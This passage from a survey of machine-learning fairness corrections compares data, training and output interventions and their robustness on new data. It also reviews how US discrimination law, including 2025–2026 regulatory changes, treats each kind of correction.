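The best rule makes 70 mistakes in group B when judged by the ratings, while rejecting everyone in the group makes 50. An ordinary model would therefore reject them all. But rejecting everyone is actually wrong about 100 people, and the best rule is wrong about 40.

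Now suppose the firm trains the model under equal opportunity, so that it must hire the same share of highly rated workers from each group. The best rule meets this requirement even on the biased ratings, since it hires 320 of 400 in group A and 40 of 50 in group B, which is 80% of each. A model that rejected everyone in group B would also have to reject everyone in group A, and would make 450 mistakes by the manager's ratings, compared with 230 for the best rule. With the constraint, the firm therefore returns to the best rule.

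Blum and Stangl prove that this works whenever group B is small enough and the best rule is accurate enough. For example, if group B is at most a third of the population and the best rule is wrong less than 25% of the time, it works unless the manager misjudges all of B's good workers. The proof concerns a constraint on training, but post-processing would find the same rule in this example. A model trained on the ratings would score the two sets of workers in group B at 0.4 and 0.1, and those in group A at 0.8 and 0.2. The manager could then hire the right people by setting thresholds of 0.3 for B and 0.5 for A.

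The choice of fairness measure affects accuracy more than the stage of correction does. The table shows which corrections can recover the best rule if the proofs' conditions hold.

| Correction | Good workers missing from the records | Good workers rated as poor | Both kinds of bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Equalized odds | Yes | No | No |
| Reweighting group B's good ratings | Yes | Yes | No |

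Equalized odds fails when ratings are wrong because it relies on the false positive rate, which is calculated from those ratings. The best rule hires 20% of the workers the manager rated poor in group A and 40% of those in group B, so it appears unfair. Reweighting fails when two biases cancel out in the totals. If the records also omit many of group B's poor workers, both groups can have the same share of good ratings, and the weights change nothing.

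All of this assumes that the groups have equal true base rates and are equally easy to predict. Neither is true in the opening lending example, where equal opportunity would reduce accuracy even with perfect records. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extends the result to other kinds of data and model, but still requires the most accurate model to be fair on the unbiased data.

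Evidence from real data is scarce, because researchers rarely have both biased and reliable labels for the same people. Defrance and colleagues used a dataset that has both for 856 school students. The biased labels are people's guesses about how well each student would do, and the more reliable ones are the students' actual results. As models trained on the guesses became fairer, their accuracy fell when measured against the guesses but rose when measured against the actual results. The methods that had looked best on the guesses did worse on the actual results.

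One small dataset can't establish how often this happens, and the actual results may contain some bias too. But it shows that both the ranking of methods and the size of the trade-off can depend on the labels. Cruz and Hardt's ranking is probably less affected by this problem than most, because Defrance and colleagues see no label bias in the census data. A similar ranking based on hiring decisions or arrests would deserve more suspicion.

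### What would settle the question for images and text

Cruz and Hardt did not test images or text, and the other benchmarks only partly fill that gap. Han and colleagues included photographs of faces and online comments, but no post-processing. HSIC, their best method on tabular data, did relatively worse on images, so a ranking from one kind of data may not hold for another. Zhang and colleagues tested both stages on photographs, but separately.

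A convincing test would repeat Cruz and Hardt's procedure on several image and text tasks. Researchers would train ordinary and fairness-trained networks from the same starting point with similar computing budgets, unprocess all of them, and compare them at equal gaps. They would have to do this with and without access to each person's group at decision time, since photographs and comments often don't include that information. They would also need some test labels more reliable than the training labels, such as careful expert judgments of whether a comment is abusive.

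A fairness-trained network could be less accurate than an ordinary one after both have been unprocessed, but more accurate when both are held to a 5-point gap. This reversal would show that fairness training had kept useful information that thresholds on the ordinary network could not recover, as in the counterexample of Woodworth and colleagues. If the network with the most accurate scores instead still made the most accurate decisions at every gap, developers of image and text classifiers could also train for accuracy first and correct the decisions afterwards.

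## Which corrections hold up on new data and in use

Cruz and Hardt's benchmark tested corrections on people from the same surveys that supplied the training data. A bank that uses a correction faces more uncertainty. A good test result may have depended on which records were used for training. The bank may expand into a region with different applicants, or its supplier may retrain the model or replace the data behind it. Applicants may also fare worse even as the bank's fairness measure improves.

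### A different random split

Friedler, Scheidegger and colleagues (2018), in *A comparative study of fairness-enhancing interventions in machine learning*, checked how much results depend on chance. Their five datasets ranged from 118 firefighters seeking promotion to about 30,000 people in a US census survey, and included 1,000 German borrowers and two sets of COMPAS defendants. They split each dataset at random ten times, with two-thirds for training and one-third for testing, and ran the same methods on every split. The fairness methods were the disparate impact remover, which repairs the data, and three methods that change the training. They tested no post-processing methods.

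A single method's results differed widely depending on how the data were divided into training and test sets. Friedler and colleagues call this variation "tremendous". They measured it by the standard deviation over the ten runs, which the paper plots but doesn't list. On the census data, one in-processing method seemed to offer the best balance between accuracy and equal treatment of men and women, but its fairness varied so much between runs that they thought it might be a worse choice than it looked.

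Part of this spread is measurement noise. The German test sets, each a third of the data, had 333 people. If 60 of them were under 25, and a model approved 70% of each age group in the long run, the measured gap in approval rates would have a standard deviation of about 6.5 percentage points. The census test sets had about 10,000 people, which reduces this noise to about 1 point. A large spread there suggests that the methods produced different models from slightly different training records. Friedler and colleagues recommend reporting results from several random splits, and a bank could test methods this way before choosing one.

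### Small groups and reused records

Thresholds can also look better or worse depending on how researchers set and test them, as Narla found in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026). Narla used group-specific thresholds to aim for demographic parity in models from eight evaluations, in areas such as criminal justice, lending, healthcare and education. Two of the evaluations used the same law-school data. Each case paired one evaluation with one kind of model. The thresholds narrowed the gap between groups' rates of positive decisions in 9 of the 14 cases where it started above 20 percentage points, but widened it in 3 of the 4 cases where it started below 5 points.

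Two checks reversed all five failures among the cases with large gaps.

| Case | Gap before and after, original test | Gap before and after, with the check |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, logistic regression | 54.5 → 71.4 | 38.5 → 18.7 |
| COMPAS, random forest | 56.8 → 71.4 | 20.2 → 16.3 |
| Census income, logistic regression | 30.1 → 34.8 | 30.1 → 11.4 |
| Census income, gradient boosting | 30.2 → 37.3 | 30.2 → 7.8 |
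| Student results, random forest | 23.5 → 36.3 | 23.5 → 0.7 |

The check for COMPAS and the census data was to set a minimum group size. The COMPAS test data included seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant. Narla measured the gap between the groups with the highest and lowest rates, and a group of one always has a rate of 0% or 100%. Leaving out groups with fewer than 30 test records removed only 8 of 1,235 defendants. The thresholds then narrowed the gap for every model.

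The thresholds for the student data worked poorly on new students because Narla had chosen them on the same records that trained the model. A random forest can almost memorize its training records, so its scores for them are close to 0 or 1, while many new students get scores in between. Thresholds chosen on records held back from training worked much better.

The evidence for this last reversal is weak, however, because the dataset has only 395 students. If a fifth of them were in the test set, as with the COMPAS records, the measured gap would have a standard error of roughly 11 points. Held-out thresholds also gave smaller improvements than the original ones for the other two kinds of model, in both the education and the health data.

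Thresholds did only slight harm to models that were already nearly fair. The gaps in these models grew by 0.1, 1.1 and 2.2 points, and all stayed well below the 10 points Narla treats as acceptable. Two of the three cases compared types of business, such as partnerships and corporations, rather than groups of people. These results are a reason to measure the gap before correcting it, but they are not evidence that thresholds do serious damage.

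### A new population

Random splits only reshuffle the same people, so they don't test whether a correction holds in a different population. In the lending example, the bank could reach demographic parity by approving all the high scorers in both groups and a random 300 of group B's 800 low scorers (37.5%). If it used the same rule in a region where group B had 400 high scorers and 600 low scorers, and group A was unchanged, it would approve 62.5% of group B and 50% of group A, creating a gap in the other direction. A model trained for parity in the old region, or on reweighted records from there, could fail in a similar way.

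Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) found in *Retiring Adult* that a model with demographic parity between racial groups in one US state can lose it in another. Using census data, they trained models in one state to predict who earned more than $50,000, set thresholds to achieve parity there, and applied the models in the other 49 states. Accuracy and the racial gap both varied unpredictably. They didn't test pre-processing or in-processing, so the results don't show whether corrections at those stages would have held up better.

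One study trained models on nationwide data from 2014, correcting the data with learned fair representations, the training with the reductions approach, or the outputs with group thresholds, and then tested them on each year up to 2018. Accuracy fell slightly, but the racial gaps barely changed from year to year under any of the corrections. A stable gap can still be a large one, though, because some corrections do little to begin with. In a separate nationwide test, learned fair representations narrowed the gap between white and Black people only from 17.7 to 16.6 points, while thresholds narrowed it to 0.3.

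Ding and colleagues do not explain why fairness lasted better over time than between states. The national population may have changed less in four years than populations differ from one state to another. A national organisation can fit a model and its thresholds separately in each state. Doing so raised accuracy from 79.2% to 80.2% and kept the gap below 1 point, although uncorrected models gained about as much accuracy from local training.

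Lamba and colleagues, whose comparison favoured thresholds, tested every method on data from later periods than the training data. They expected scores to drift, so they carried forward each group's number of places instead of its threshold. For example, if equal recall had required 75 places for Black people and 25 for white people, those numbers would stay fixed in the next period, whatever the scores were. The programme would always fill 100 places, though recall could still become unequal if need rose in one group.

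Adjusting the training data before in-processing can make results fairer on a new population. *Improving Fair Training under Correlation Shifts* (2023) deals with changes in how strongly outcomes are related to group membership. On synthetic data and COMPAS, adjusting the data and then applying in-processing gave fairer results than in-processing alone. It also gave fairer results than training several models on the original data and keeping those that were fair under the new conditions, even though that method used exact information about what the test data would look like.

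A bank entering a new region rarely knows that much. *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings* (2022) warns that a correction made on the original population provably carries over only in specific settings. The bank has to measure fairness again in the new region, whether it corrected the data, the training or the outputs. Resetting thresholds for demographic parity then requires only the new applicants' scores and groups, but resetting them for equalized odds also requires loan outcomes, and defaults can take years to occur.

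### Changes elsewhere in the system

A correction can fail even when the applicants stay the same. Thresholds depend on one model's scores, so the bank has to check them whenever its supplier retrains the model. If the supplier corrected the training instead, it has to repeat that correction each time it retrains.

*Where to Intervene?* (Angelozzi and Arcolezi, 2026) compares eight fairness methods, covering corrections to data, training and outputs, on models trained with synthetic data. Some organisations protect privacy by replacing real records with synthetic ones that have similar statistics. Differential privacy adds noise to limit how much any one person's record can affect the result, but the noise can make models less accurate and less fair. Angelozzi and Arcolezi trained three kinds of model on synthetic versions of four datasets, at 12 levels of privacy, and tested them on real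 records.

Compared with no correction, the fairness methods narrowed the gap in true positive rates by 11.9 percentage points on average and the gap in positive decisions by 8.8 points. But the gap in overall accuracy between the groups grew by 2.0 points. To compare the stages, Angelozzi and Arcolezi combined performance and fairness in one score, where lower is better:

$$S = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}(1-U)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}m^2}.$$

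Here $m$ is the gap between groups in either true positive rates or rates of positive decisions, and $U$ is accuracy or F1, which combines the share of positive cases a model finds with the share of its positive decisions that are right. The best post-processing method beat the best pre-processing method in 72.8% of comparisons and the best in-processing method in 79.2%. Its average advantage was 0.020 over pre-processing and 0.029 over in-processing. For a model that is 80% accurate, an advantage of 0.02 is about what the bank would gain by narrowing the gap from 12 points to 5.

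Angelozzi and Arcolezi suggest that post-processing did better because it adjusts decisions directly, while the other methods have to learn a correction from noisy records. In the main experiments, post-processing also had the advantage of using real records to set its adjustments, but it still did better when it used privacy-protected records instead.

Methods from the same stage behaved differently. Reweighing narrowed the gaps steadily but lowered accuracy somewhat. Learned fair representations brought the gaps close to zero but lowered accuracy much more, and on COMPAS they occasionally erased one of the two outcomes from the data, so no model could learn from it. The reductions approach preserved accuracy, but its random mixture of models narrowed the gaps only moderately, and its single-model version hardly narrowed them at all.

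### Adding a second correction

If a model is still unfair after one correction, a developer may add another at a later stage. Ghai, Mishra and Mueller (2022), in *Cascaded Debiasing*, tested 50 combinations of two or three corrections on four datasets. Two corrections made a model fairer than one more often than not, though a single correction did better in 44% of comparisons. Adding a third did not improve fairness any more often, and it reduced accuracy or F1 in 75% of comparisons. Results depended heavily on which corrections were combined. One combination that ended with reject option classification was among the best, but replacing that final step with the equalized-odds correction made it one of the worst.

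A second correction helps mainly when the first leaves a large gap between groups. Nagireddy, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Function Composition in Trustworthy Machine Learning*, tested nine sequences of corrections on seven datasets. They divided the disadvantaged group's rate of positive decisions by the other group's, so 1 means equal rates. In the cases they show where this ratio was still below 0.8 after correcting the data, adding reject option classification always improved it, but adding group thresholds or a correction during training did not help. When correcting the data had already brought the ratio close to 1, another correction often made the model unfair to the other group.

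Suppose a bank approves 50% of group A, and reweighing has raised group B's approval rate from 20% to 30%. A second correction that adds 15 points brings group B to 45%, close to parity. If reweighing had already raised the rate to 48%, the same addition would take it to 63%.

The original model's unfairness is a poor predictor of whether both corrections are necessary. Nagireddy and colleagues found that adding reject option classification to an in-processing method helped on three datasets where the original model was quite unfair. The original model was also quite unfair on a dataset about access to bank accounts in Africa, but there the two corrections together badly overshot. A developer should therefore measure the gap after each correction and add another only if the remaining gap is large enough. Extra corrections also made a standard method for explaining individual decisions less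 faithful to the model.

### When the measure improves but people do worse

A correction can meet its fairness target and still harm the people it is supposed to help. In Narla's data from the online lender Lending Club, one model predicted default 2.8 times as often for borrowers in the lowest income quarter as for those in the highest. Thresholds brought this ratio to 0.97, almost exact parity, by raising the predicted default rate in every income group from under 4% to about 40%. Only 20% of borrowers in the data defaulted.

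A lender that refused everyone predicted to default would turn away many more poor borrowers than before. Narla also chose the new thresholds to maximize balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to accuracy for defaulters and for repayers, and this may explain some of the increase. An auditor who looked only at the ratio would miss the increase, whatever its cause.

Ghai and colleagues found a similar problem in census data on income. Thirteen corrections or combinations narrowed the gap between men's and women's false negative rates, but ten of them raised the rate for at least one sex. Across all four datasets, as the number of corrections rose from none to three, average F1 fell from 69% to 61% for the advantaged groups and from 63% to 49% for the disadvantaged groups.

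Correcting for one protected attribute can also increase bias on another, according to research cited in *Software Fairness Dilemma* (2025). A bank that monitors only the gap between men and women would not notice if its correction widened the gap between racial groups. It can guard against these failures by tracking approval and error rates for every group, as well as the gaps between groups.

### Who can keep a correction working

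To detect when a correction stops working, Narla proposes a monitor that measures the gap at regular intervals, adds up the amounts by which it exceeds 11 percentage points, and raises an alarm when the total passes 10 points. A gap that settled at 15 points would set off the alarm at the third check.

Narla tested the monitor on 21 corrected models, simulating a shift by moving each gap 60% of the way back to its original size. The monitor flagged nine models almost immediately because the correction had never brought their gaps below 10 points. Seven or eight checks into the shift, it flagged five more, and it never flagged the remaining seven. Because the shift was simulated, the test shows how the monitor responds to a decline but not how often corrections decline in real use.

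The engineering work needed to repair a correction depends on the stage at which it is applied. Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *An Operational Perspective to Fairness Interventions*, draw on the needs of large online platforms such as LinkedIn, where most of them worked. Many such companies have one central fairness team, which can attach post-processing to many models without knowing how each works, and can test a model with and without it. In-processing requires a deeper understanding of each model, because a penalty that works for one kind may not work for another. Pre-processing requires detailed knowledge of the features, which is hard to apply across a whole company. Hsu and colleagues argue this qualitatively and did not measure engineering time.

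Public software projects, by contrast, use pre-processing more often than post-processing. *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software* (2025) examined projects that use fairness tools on the code-sharing site GitHub and found pre-processing in 37.9% and post-processing in 17.2%. Some of these projects may be exercises or demonstrations, so the figures do not show which corrections organisations maintain for years.

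A company also cannot keep using group thresholds if it loses access to people's group membership. Hsu and colleagues used ten datasets to test how much fairness a company could achieve with less group data, measured by calibration error in the worst-served group. Methods that used no group data did not consistently beat a model tuned only for accuracy. Using group membership as a feature at every stage, including the final decision, worked most consistently. For neural networks, a training method that focused on the worst-calibrated group also often helped, and it needed group data only during training.

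## Which corrections discrimination law permits

Discrimination law in the United States and Europe restricts decisions that depend on attributes such as race or sex, including decisions meant to help a disadvantaged group. Separate thresholds for each group did best in the accuracy studies, but they are the hardest correction to defend legally because they use the attribute to judge every new applicant. Corrections that use the attribute only in training, or that change what the model predicts, carry less legal risk, although the US government has begun to question some of them too.

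### Unequal treatment and unequal results

US law recognizes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected attribute. A bank that refuses an applicant because she is a woman commits it, and a bank that approves her for that reason may too. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral practice harms one group more than others. The Supreme Court recognized it in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), where an employer required a high-school education or a passing score on an intelligence test. Both requirements disproportionately excluded Black workers, and neither had much to do with job performance.

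Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII, the main federal law on employment discrimination, in 1991. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), by the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, sets out the three steps of a case. The worker must show that a particular practice causes the disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with a smaller disparity. An employer could therefore lose a case over an accurate hiring model if an equally accurate and fairer one was available. This gives developers a legal reason to search for such a model, as the investigators did for the lender Upstart.

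The usual standard for the first step is the 80% (or four-fifths) guideline, which comes from rules that federal agencies adopted in 1978 and is the basis of Feldman and colleagues' test. A firm that hires 60% of male applicants and 20% of female applicants clearly fails, because the women's rate is only 33% of the men's. An employer that fails can still defend itself by justifying its practice.

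The guideline compares only selection rates, so it is a loose form of demographic parity. A model can satisfy equalized odds and still fail it. In the opening lending example, a bank that approved 80% of good borrowers and 20% of defaulters in both groups would approve 50% of group A and 39% of group B, a ratio of 78%. The guideline covers employment rather than lending, but a hiring model with the same numbers would narrowly fail it.

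### A separate threshold for each group

An employer that tries to correct a disparate impact can commit disparate treatment. New Haven, Connecticut, gave its firefighters a promotion exam on which white candidates did better than the others. If the city had used the results, it would have promoted no Black firefighters and might have faced a disparate-impact suit, so it threw the results out. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment, because the city had acted on race without a "strong basis in evidence" that it would have lost such a suit.

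Group thresholds are more open to legal challenge than New Haven's decision was, because they treat two applicants with the same score differently based on their group, whereas the city discarded everyone's results. For employment tests, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 bans employers from adjusting scores or using different cut-offs by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Congress was reacting to "race-norming", in which agencies ranked each candidate only against others of the same race. A court would still have to decide whether a particular model's score counts as a test.

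*Affirmative Algorithms* (Ho and Xiang, 2020) compares group thresholds with the admissions system that the Supreme Court struck down in *Gratz v. Bollinger* (2003). The University of Michigan gave applicants from underrepresented minorities 20 extra points on a 150-point scale, which had the same effect as lowering their cut-off by 20 points. Ho and Xiang conclude that separate thresholds for credit scores would also violate the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the federal law against discrimination in lending.

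Courts have been unreceptive to the defense that a rule merely reflects a statistical fact, which a bank might raise for its thresholds if group B's scores understate how often its members repay. In *Craig v. Boren* (1976), the Supreme Court struck down a higher drinking age for men, although police had arrested 2% of young men for drunk driving and only 0.18% of young women. In another case, it ruled that a pension plan could not charge women more, even though women lived about five years longer on average. It also ruled against Seattle's school district, despite the district's good intentions, for using race as a tiebreaker for places in oversubscribed schools to keep them integrated.

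Government agencies face an additional constraint because the Constitution guarantees everyone equal protection of the laws. A court will uphold an agency's use of race only if it passes strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling purpose and a method narrowly tailored to it. Universities could once pass this test by treating race as one consideration in a "holistic" review of each applicant. The Supreme Court largely ended that option in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), when it ruled against the admissions programmes of Harvard and the University of North Carolina.

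The ruling also weakens an argument some researchers had made for fairness methods, that a model uses race alongside hundreds of other features, much as a holistic admissions office did. Ho and Xiang had already doubted this argument in 2020. Michigan's points system also counted grades, test scores, essays and many other factors, but the Court still struck it down.

If someone challenged the group thresholds from the Los Angeles or Oregon project in court, the agency would have to justify using race at all. Showing that the thresholds reduced accuracy only slightly would not be a defence.

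### Defending a correction that uses race

Legal scholars disagree about whether that justification is available and when a developer needs one. Jason Bent argued in *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal?* (2020) that an employer's best defence is to treat the correction as a voluntary affirmative-action plan. Supreme Court decisions from 1979 and 1987 allow such plans under Title VII in limited circumstances. According to the employers' association ASE, the employer must typically identify a manifest imbalance in a traditionally segregated job category. The remedy must be temporary and narrowly tailored, and must not unnecessarily harm other employees' interests.

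Ho and Xiang look instead to cases about government contracts. Courts have allowed a city to favour minority-owned firms when it has strong evidence of discrimination that it is responsible for, and the size of the remedy fits that evidence. Suppose a city's hiring model selects 50% of white applicants and 20% of Black applicants, and the city can trace 10 points of that gap to its own past discrimination. On this reasoning, it could defend a correction of about 10 points. The other 20 might come from schools or the wider labour market, and the city could not use race to remove them.

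This fits poorly with the usual fairness measures. Demographic parity and equalized odds allow little or no gap between groups, whatever caused it. Ho and Xiang's approach requires a causal estimate before any correction, and such estimates are hard to obtain. Sariola and colleagues could attribute a gap in callbacks to age discrimination only because researchers had run a field experiment. But the approach remains available after the Harvard decision, which left remedies for specific, identified discrimination among the few purposes that can justify a government's use of race.

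Deborah Hellman, in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), argues that the law is less of a barrier than many developers assume. She distinguishes using race to make a prediction more accurate from treating people differently because of it. An example from Ho and Xiang illustrates the difference. A technology company predicts applicants' job performance partly from the number of elective computer-science courses they took. This number predicts performance well for the majority group but hardly at all for minority applicants, many of whom avoided the electives because they felt alienated in them.

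A model that ignores race will reject capable minority applicants for having taken few electives. A model that uses race can give the electives less weight for those applicants, and the company can then apply one threshold to everybody. The model uses race to weigh another fact about the applicant, without adding points for belonging to a group. Hellman's distinction gives the company a principled defence, but a court could still reject it, since the pension plan lost its case even though it used sex to make its predictions more accurate.

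### Models that don't see the attribute in use

Developers can try to avoid the problem by using group data only in training. The reductions approach can work this way, as can adversarial debiasing if the developer leaves group data out of the predictor's inputs. The finished model never receives an applicant's race or sex, so two people with identical files always get the same score.

In *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* (2018), Zachary Lipton, Julian McAuley and Alexandra Chouldechova found that a model that uses group membership in training but not in prediction can still treat groups differently, because it learns to use other features as stand-ins. If those features together reveal a person's group perfectly, a flexible enough model can exactly reproduce the effect of setting a separate threshold for each group. If they reveal it only partly, the model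 also treats members of the same group differently because of irrelevant features.

They illustrate this with a hypothetical firm that hires purely on experience. It selects 60 of 100 male applicants and 20 of 100 female applicants. Long hair is unrelated to experience, but 80% of the women and 20% of the men have it. A model trained for demographic parity can favour long hair until the firm hires 40 of each. The table compares this with setting separate thresholds for men and women.

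| Change from the original decisions | Separate thresholds | Model that favours long hair |
|---|---|---|
| Additional women hired | 20 | 22, all with long hair |
| Women who lose their places | 0 | 2, both with short hair |
| Additional men hired | 0 | 3, all with long hair |
| Men who lose their places | 20 | 23, all with short hair |

The model changes 50 decisions where separate thresholds would change 40, and the extra ten changes don't affect how many people of each sex are selected. It also picks less experienced women with long hair over more experienced women with short hair. Lipton and his co-authors showed that, if a firm has accurate predictions, separate thresholds give the most accurate decisions for any chosen level of parity, so hiding the attribute can at best match them.

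This inefficiency can become a legal problem. Narrow tailoring favours the method that achieves its purpose with the least harm, and Ho and Xiang point out that a model that ignores group membership may be both less accurate and less fair than another available model. A government agency that used such a model could struggle to show that its correction was narrowly tailored. Withholding race from the model lowers the risk that a court will find a racial classification, but it may weaken the agency's case if the court finds one anyway.

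### Changing the data or the target

Bent's defence, like Ho and Xiang's, starts from the assumption that a race-aware correction needs special justification. Kim (2022), in *Race-Aware Algorithms*, argues that the first question should instead be whether the correction discriminates against anyone. An employer that advertises more widely to attract a more diverse pool of applicants acts with race in mind, but courts have not treated that as discrimination. Kim puts some corrections to models in the same category, including repairs to unrepresentative data and changes to what the model predicts.

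Kim's main argument is that a correction takes something from white applicants only if they were entitled to a different model. Developers choose the data, features, target and learning method, and different reasonable choices often produce models that are equally accurate overall but disagree about individuals. An applicant whom one of these models would have approved therefore has no special claim to that model. She also regards some corrections as likely unlawful and others, including some that use race when making a prediction, as legally uncertain.

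The baseline argument is strongest before a model has scored anybody. If the bank raises group A's threshold after the model is finished, it can list the applicants who would have received loans under the old threshold. *Ricci* fits this pattern. The firefighters had already taken the exam and knew that the city would otherwise have used the results. The Court said that an employer may consider, before giving a test, how to design it to be fair to everyone.

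The Justice Department now takes a much stricter view. In its June 2026 opinion, the Office of Legal Counsel argues that even race-neutral steps are intentional discrimination if their purpose is to alter the racial balance. On that reading, a bank that drops a feature to approve more Black applicants discriminates against the white applicants who are rejected as a result. The opinion relies on *Louisiana v. Callais*, a 2026 Supreme Court decision about voting districts, and on a dissent that Justice Alito wrote when the Court declined to review a ruling that upheld a school's race-neutral admissions policy. The office's opinions guide federal agencies but don't bind the courts, so Kim's position remains arguable.

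If courts adopted the stricter view, a developer's reasons would matter as much as the method. Changing the health tool that Obermeyer and colleagues studied to predict illness instead of cost would be fairly safe, because a hospital has a medical reason to make the change even if it does not affect the racial mix. A bank that tried 50 sets of features and kept the one with the smallest racial gap would find its choice harder to justify, unless the chosen model was also at least as accurate.

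The stage at which a correction is made is therefore only a rough guide to whether it is legal. The table shows when each correction needs to know a person's group and where the main risk lies. Its entries are inferred from how the methods work and from the cases above.

| Correction | Needs group data to build | Needs each new applicant's group | Main risk in US law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group thresholds (post-processing) | Yes | Yes | Different treatment of people with equal scores |
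| Disparate impact remover (pre-processing) | Yes | Yes | Close resemblance to race-norming |
| Second model added to the scores, as Ţifrea and colleagues propose (post-processing) | Yes | No | Use of stand-ins for the group |
| Reductions approach (in-processing) | Yes | No | Use of stand-ins for the group |
| Reweighing (pre-processing) | Yes | No | Purpose of changing the racial balance |
| New target, such as illness instead of cost | No | No | Purpose, if the change has no other reason |

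The disparate impact remover is the clearest exception to the idea that earlier corrections are legally safer, because it ranks applicants within their own group, as race-norming did.

### The retreat from disparate impact in the United States

Until 2025, US lenders and employers risked a disparate-impact claim if they ignored a gap between groups, and a disparate-treatment claim if they corrected it clumsily. The federal government has since stopped enforcing much of disparate-impact law.

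In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which told agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact liability. That August, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation removed disparate impact from its examination manual, and it now looks only for disparate treatment (OBA, *Disparate impact deleted from FDIC exam manual*, 2025).

The change that matters most to lenders is in Regulation B, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's (CFPB) detailed rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Since 1977 those rules had said that Congress intended an "effects test", meaning disparate impact, to apply to credit. The new version, published in the Federal Register on 22 April 2026 and effective 21 July, states that the Act does not provide for an effects test. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, an analysis by a consumer-law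 group that opposes the change, reproduces the old and new wording.

Under an official comment on the new text, a neutral criterion is still unlawful if a lender designs or applies it as a proxy to advantage or disadvantage people because of a protected characteristic. The word "advantage" could restrict in-processing. A bank that deliberately trained a model to raise group B's approvals through features that reveal group membership might violate this rule, even though the model was never given anyone's group. The comment's effect on fairness training will depend on how regulators and courts interpret the lender's intention.

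The Act's explicit exemption for "special purpose credit programs" has also narrowed. These programs serve disadvantaged groups, and a bank could use them to lend on easier terms to people whom its ordinary standards would exclude. As the law firm Cooley explains in *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, a for-profit lender may no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies. If it uses another protected characteristic, such as age, it must have evidence for each participant that the characteristic would otherwise have kept them from getting the credit.

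In August 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which also enforces the Act against some lenders, announced that it would stop bringing disparate-impact claims altogether. In the *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and “Unfair Discrimination” Claims*, the FTC argues that almost any policy affects some groups more than others, so a business can reliably protect itself only by balancing its results by race, and that doing so is itself discrimination. The statement also lists the four-fifths guideline among statistical methods the FTC considers suspect. The FTC says it will continue to bring disparate-treatment claims in credit.

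The FTC's worry about racial balancing has some basis, since group thresholds are one way of doing it. But disparate-impact law never required thresholds. A lender could satisfy it by showing a business need for its practice, or by adopting an equally effective alternative that used no group data in decisions. Removing disparate-impact liability also leaves a gap that matters especially for models, because disparate treatment usually requires proof of intent, and a model can disadvantage a group without anyone intending it. The health tool's developers set out to predict costs, and an investigator looking for racist motives might have found none.

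Employment law has changed less, because Congress itself wrote disparate impact into Title VII. The Office of Legal Counsel accepts this in its opinion but reads the statute narrowly. It would presume that tests and other selection procedures are job-related, and would hold an employer liable only for irrational or arbitrary ones. It would also require workers to prove that the practice itself, rather than outside factors, caused the disparity. The Office calls the existing guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) unconstitutional and the EEOC's affirmative-action regulations unlawful, which makes Bent's defence riskier for an employer to rely on.

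The four-fifths measure comes from those guidelines, which the EEOC has since moved to withdraw. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. According to the National Law Review, the government's agenda projected final action in November 2026, effective January 2027. The EEOC says the withdrawal would not change how other agencies interpret the guidelines.

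None of these steps abolishes the disparate-impact doctrine. National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that the opinion does not amend Title VII and that workers can still sue on their own behalf or under state law. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act, which applies to mortgages, covers disparate impact. That ruling stands even though the housing department proposed in January 2026 to repeal its own disparate-impact regulation. For other loans, NCLC lists California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York among the states with strong laws. New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders in writing that a decision with a disparate impact may be unlawful there.

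The CFPB's rule also faces two lawsuits. The National Fair Housing Alliance filed the first in Washington, DC, in May 2026. The Alliance argues that the rule conflicts with the Act and that the CFPB failed to answer substantive comments, of which it had received more than 60,000. The National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community developers filed the second in federal court there on 29 October, as Rouzer (2026) reported in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* described the litigation as ongoing that day. A ruling for the plaintiffs could restore the effects test.

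In the meantime, a bank that lends in several states faces conflicting pressures. If its model approves 50% of group A and 20% of group B for car loans, a New York borrower might have a disparate-impact claim, while federal regulators would be more likely to object to a race-based fix. Employers have a similar problem. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reported that the Justice Department's opinion makes it harder to decide whether to keep testing for unintended bias. Stopping would be a poor way to manage the risk, because the employer would then learn about a disparity only when somebody sued.

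The most defensible course is probably to look for a model that predicts the right outcome at least as well with a smaller gap, and to record the business reasons for choosing it. Such a model is a less discriminatory alternative under state law, and it doesn't use anyone's race to decide their application. Under the Justice Department's strictest reading, even this choice could be suspect if the bank's purpose was to change the racial balance.

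### European law before and after the ranking

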